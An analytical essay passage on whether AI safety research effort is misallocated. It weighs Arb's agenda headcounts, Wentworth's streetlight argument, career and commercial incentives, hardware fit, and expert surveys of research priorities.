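Arb's reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, used public information, and did not compile funding figures. They used language models to help filter more than 3,000 links. AE Studio, a company that works on neglected approaches to alignment, found that the first version listed three of its papers under titles that didn't exist, which have since been corrected. The headcount estimates are therefore good enough to distinguish an agenda with 5 people from one with 200, but not one with 30 from one with 50.

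The review's choice of categories matters more here than the precision of its numbers. It has no separate agenda for weight-sparse transformers, other networks designed to be easy to interpret, or the formal verification of trained networks. Hardware has caused the most trouble for these methods, and the review can't show whether they have fewer researchers than they should.

At least eleven tools competed in the 2026 verification competition, despite their absence from Arb's count. Arb searched for papers that used phrases such as "AI safety" or "AI alignment", along with forum posts and the work of about 120 known safety researchers. This search would miss many people who verify neural networks, because they often belong to an older field with its own vocabulary and conferences. A method can therefore seem neglected within AI safety while another field works on it.

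Counts of organisations have a similar weakness. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counted safety organisations and their staff, but a reader replied that it probably left out dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work. Arb estimates that the field grows by about 20% a year, so any count also goes out of date quickly.

Arb acknowledges that its counts mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning work already clear enough to write a paper about. An idea that nobody can test because no GPU kernel exists for it might never reach that stage. The counts are therefore least reliable for the methods that a hardware lottery would hurt most.

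None of these counts measures how well each method suits the hardware, so none of them tests whether that affects how much work goes into the method. The comparison in the table is only a first look at the question.

### Easy problems and visible results

The alignment researcher John Wentworth's 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment* offers an explanation that doesn't involve chips. He compares most safety researchers to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

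Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each have a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows even when its outputs are misleading. She learns why the problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and switches to another topic. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge which claims are true. He produces some small results, so he continues and funders keep supporting him. The field can fill up with people like Bob in this way even if neither of them makes a mistake.

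This effect can be strong. Suppose 100 people start on an easy problem and 100 on a hard one. Each year, 80% of those still on the easy problem get results that let them continue, compared with 30% of those on the hard one. After three years, 51 people are still working on the easy problem and about 3 on the hard one, even though nobody has judged the easy problem more important.

Poor hardware fit can have the same effect. If the second group makes slow progress partly because its experiments take weeks, better software might raise its rate from 30% to 50%, and 12 or 13 people would remain after three years instead of 3. The hardware and legibility explanations therefore partly overlap, since fast experiments with a standard library help make a problem easy. Unlike the hardware explanation, Wentworth's also covers mathematics, where people can work for years without a result to show.

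Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. He thinks people who glimpse the hard part of a problem see no way to start, so they switch to something easier and justify the choice afterwards. He largely blames recruitment through university clubs, and wants the field to attract people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist. If he is right, faster kernels would do little to help solve the problems he cares about most.

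In the essay, Wentworth assumes that most safety research is aimed at the wrong problems, and he supports his account with imagined researchers instead of data. He also has a stake in the question, because he works on natural abstractions, one of the small mathematical agendas. Arb's figures only partly fit his account. They include 20 to 40 people working on extracting latent knowledge, so not everyone has done what Alice did. But many of the papers listed there test probes or other tools on models whose secrets the researchers already know, and Wentworth might well call that an easier version of the problem. He also accepts that easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

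### Careers, products and results

Some safety researchers put more weight on careers. Interpretability work teaches people to train and modify neural networks, skills that AI companies pay well for. It also offers well-defined projects with quick feedback, and other machine learning researchers can understand its papers. Someone who spends two years on the foundations of agency has fewer options if the work fails. The causation could also run the other way, since people may choose interpretability because they already enjoy machine learning.

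Hardware plays an indirect part in this explanation. Employers value experience with PyTorch, GPUs and transformers because the industry has settled on them. A researcher who learns to write logic programs or design unusual networks gains skills that fewer employers want. These standard tools could therefore influence researchers' choices even if every alternative ran quickly.

Commercial demand is the simplest explanation for why iterative alignment is the largest agenda. Companies need models that follow instructions and avoid embarrassing answers, so they employ hundreds of people to work on it. They would need these people whatever chips they used. Wentworth adds that a company racing to build powerful AI will tend to adopt a theory of safety that allows it to keep racing.

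Safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at the five large companies for which Arb gives figures. A small team gains a lot by using the training code and serving software that the rest of the company maintains, and it has few engineers to spare for anything else. Hardware and software could plausibly influence safety research inside companies in this way, though nobody has measured how often they change a team's choices.

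High costs don't always stop a company from studying a method. OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers despite the extra computation. The models were small enough for a rich company to afford, so the example is weaker evidence of what a university group would do.

Good hardware fit may help a method become popular, but disappointing results can still lead researchers to give it less priority. Sparse autoencoders suit GPUs well, and Arb lists 44 papers and posts on sparse coding, more than for any other interpretability agenda. But in 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and gave the research a lower priority. The method ran as well as before, so hardware doesn't explain the team's decision.

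### What experts consider worth doing

Even a perfect count would only measure effort. Judging whether a method is underexplored also requires an estimate of its expected value. Suppose one agenda has 100 researchers and another has 5. Two experts who agree on those numbers can still disagree about whether the small agenda is neglected. One might think that a sixth person on it would achieve ten times as much as a 101st on the large one, while the other thinks that the small agenda rests on a mistake and that five people are already too many.

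To reduce this uncertainty, O’Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) surveyed specialists in *Expert Survey*. According to the abstract of the conference version, which has the same title, 53 experts rated 105 areas of safety and security research for importance and tractability (how easy it would be to make progress). The areas rated most promising included research on how abilities emerge as models grow, better oversight of AI agents, and tests for specific dangerous capabilities such as deception and cyberattacks.

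Capability evaluations are also among the largest agendas in Arb's review, so effort there roughly matches expert opinion. This is some evidence against severe misallocation, but effort and opinion may not be independent. The 53 experts can't know all 105 areas equally well, and experts tend to know most about work that is already common.

An expert could also reasonably rate a method as less tractable because it lacks a fast kernel, which makes progress harder today. If a funder then relies on the tractability ratings, the method will get less money and its software will stay unbuilt. To find out whether hardware is causing neglect, survey designers would have to ask experts how promising each method would be after a reasonable amount of engineering.

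Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* ranks priorities separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness, and the two rankings differ. The most cost-effective priorities are basic ones, such as common resources and procedures for responding to incidents. Many of the most important are among the hardest to carry out, including research that would let more organisations use confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. That research requires work on the hardware itself, and a list sorted only by cost-effectiveness could leave it out.

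Other groups of experts emphasise different gaps. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, held a meeting of nearly 200 people in July 2026. Its report, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), describes reliability, meaning making systems safe and being able to prove it, as the underserved frontier. The report also mentions evaluations that use only a fraction of the computation available to models in real use. These evaluations already work on standard hardware, so running more of them is a matter of cost.

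*Prioritizing risks from AI* describes a larger study in which 272 experts ranked 24 kinds of risk. Such rankings can help estimate how valuable it would be to solve a problem, but not which method is most likely to solve it. If nobody has tried a method at scale, experts have little basis for estimating whether it will work, however many of them take part.
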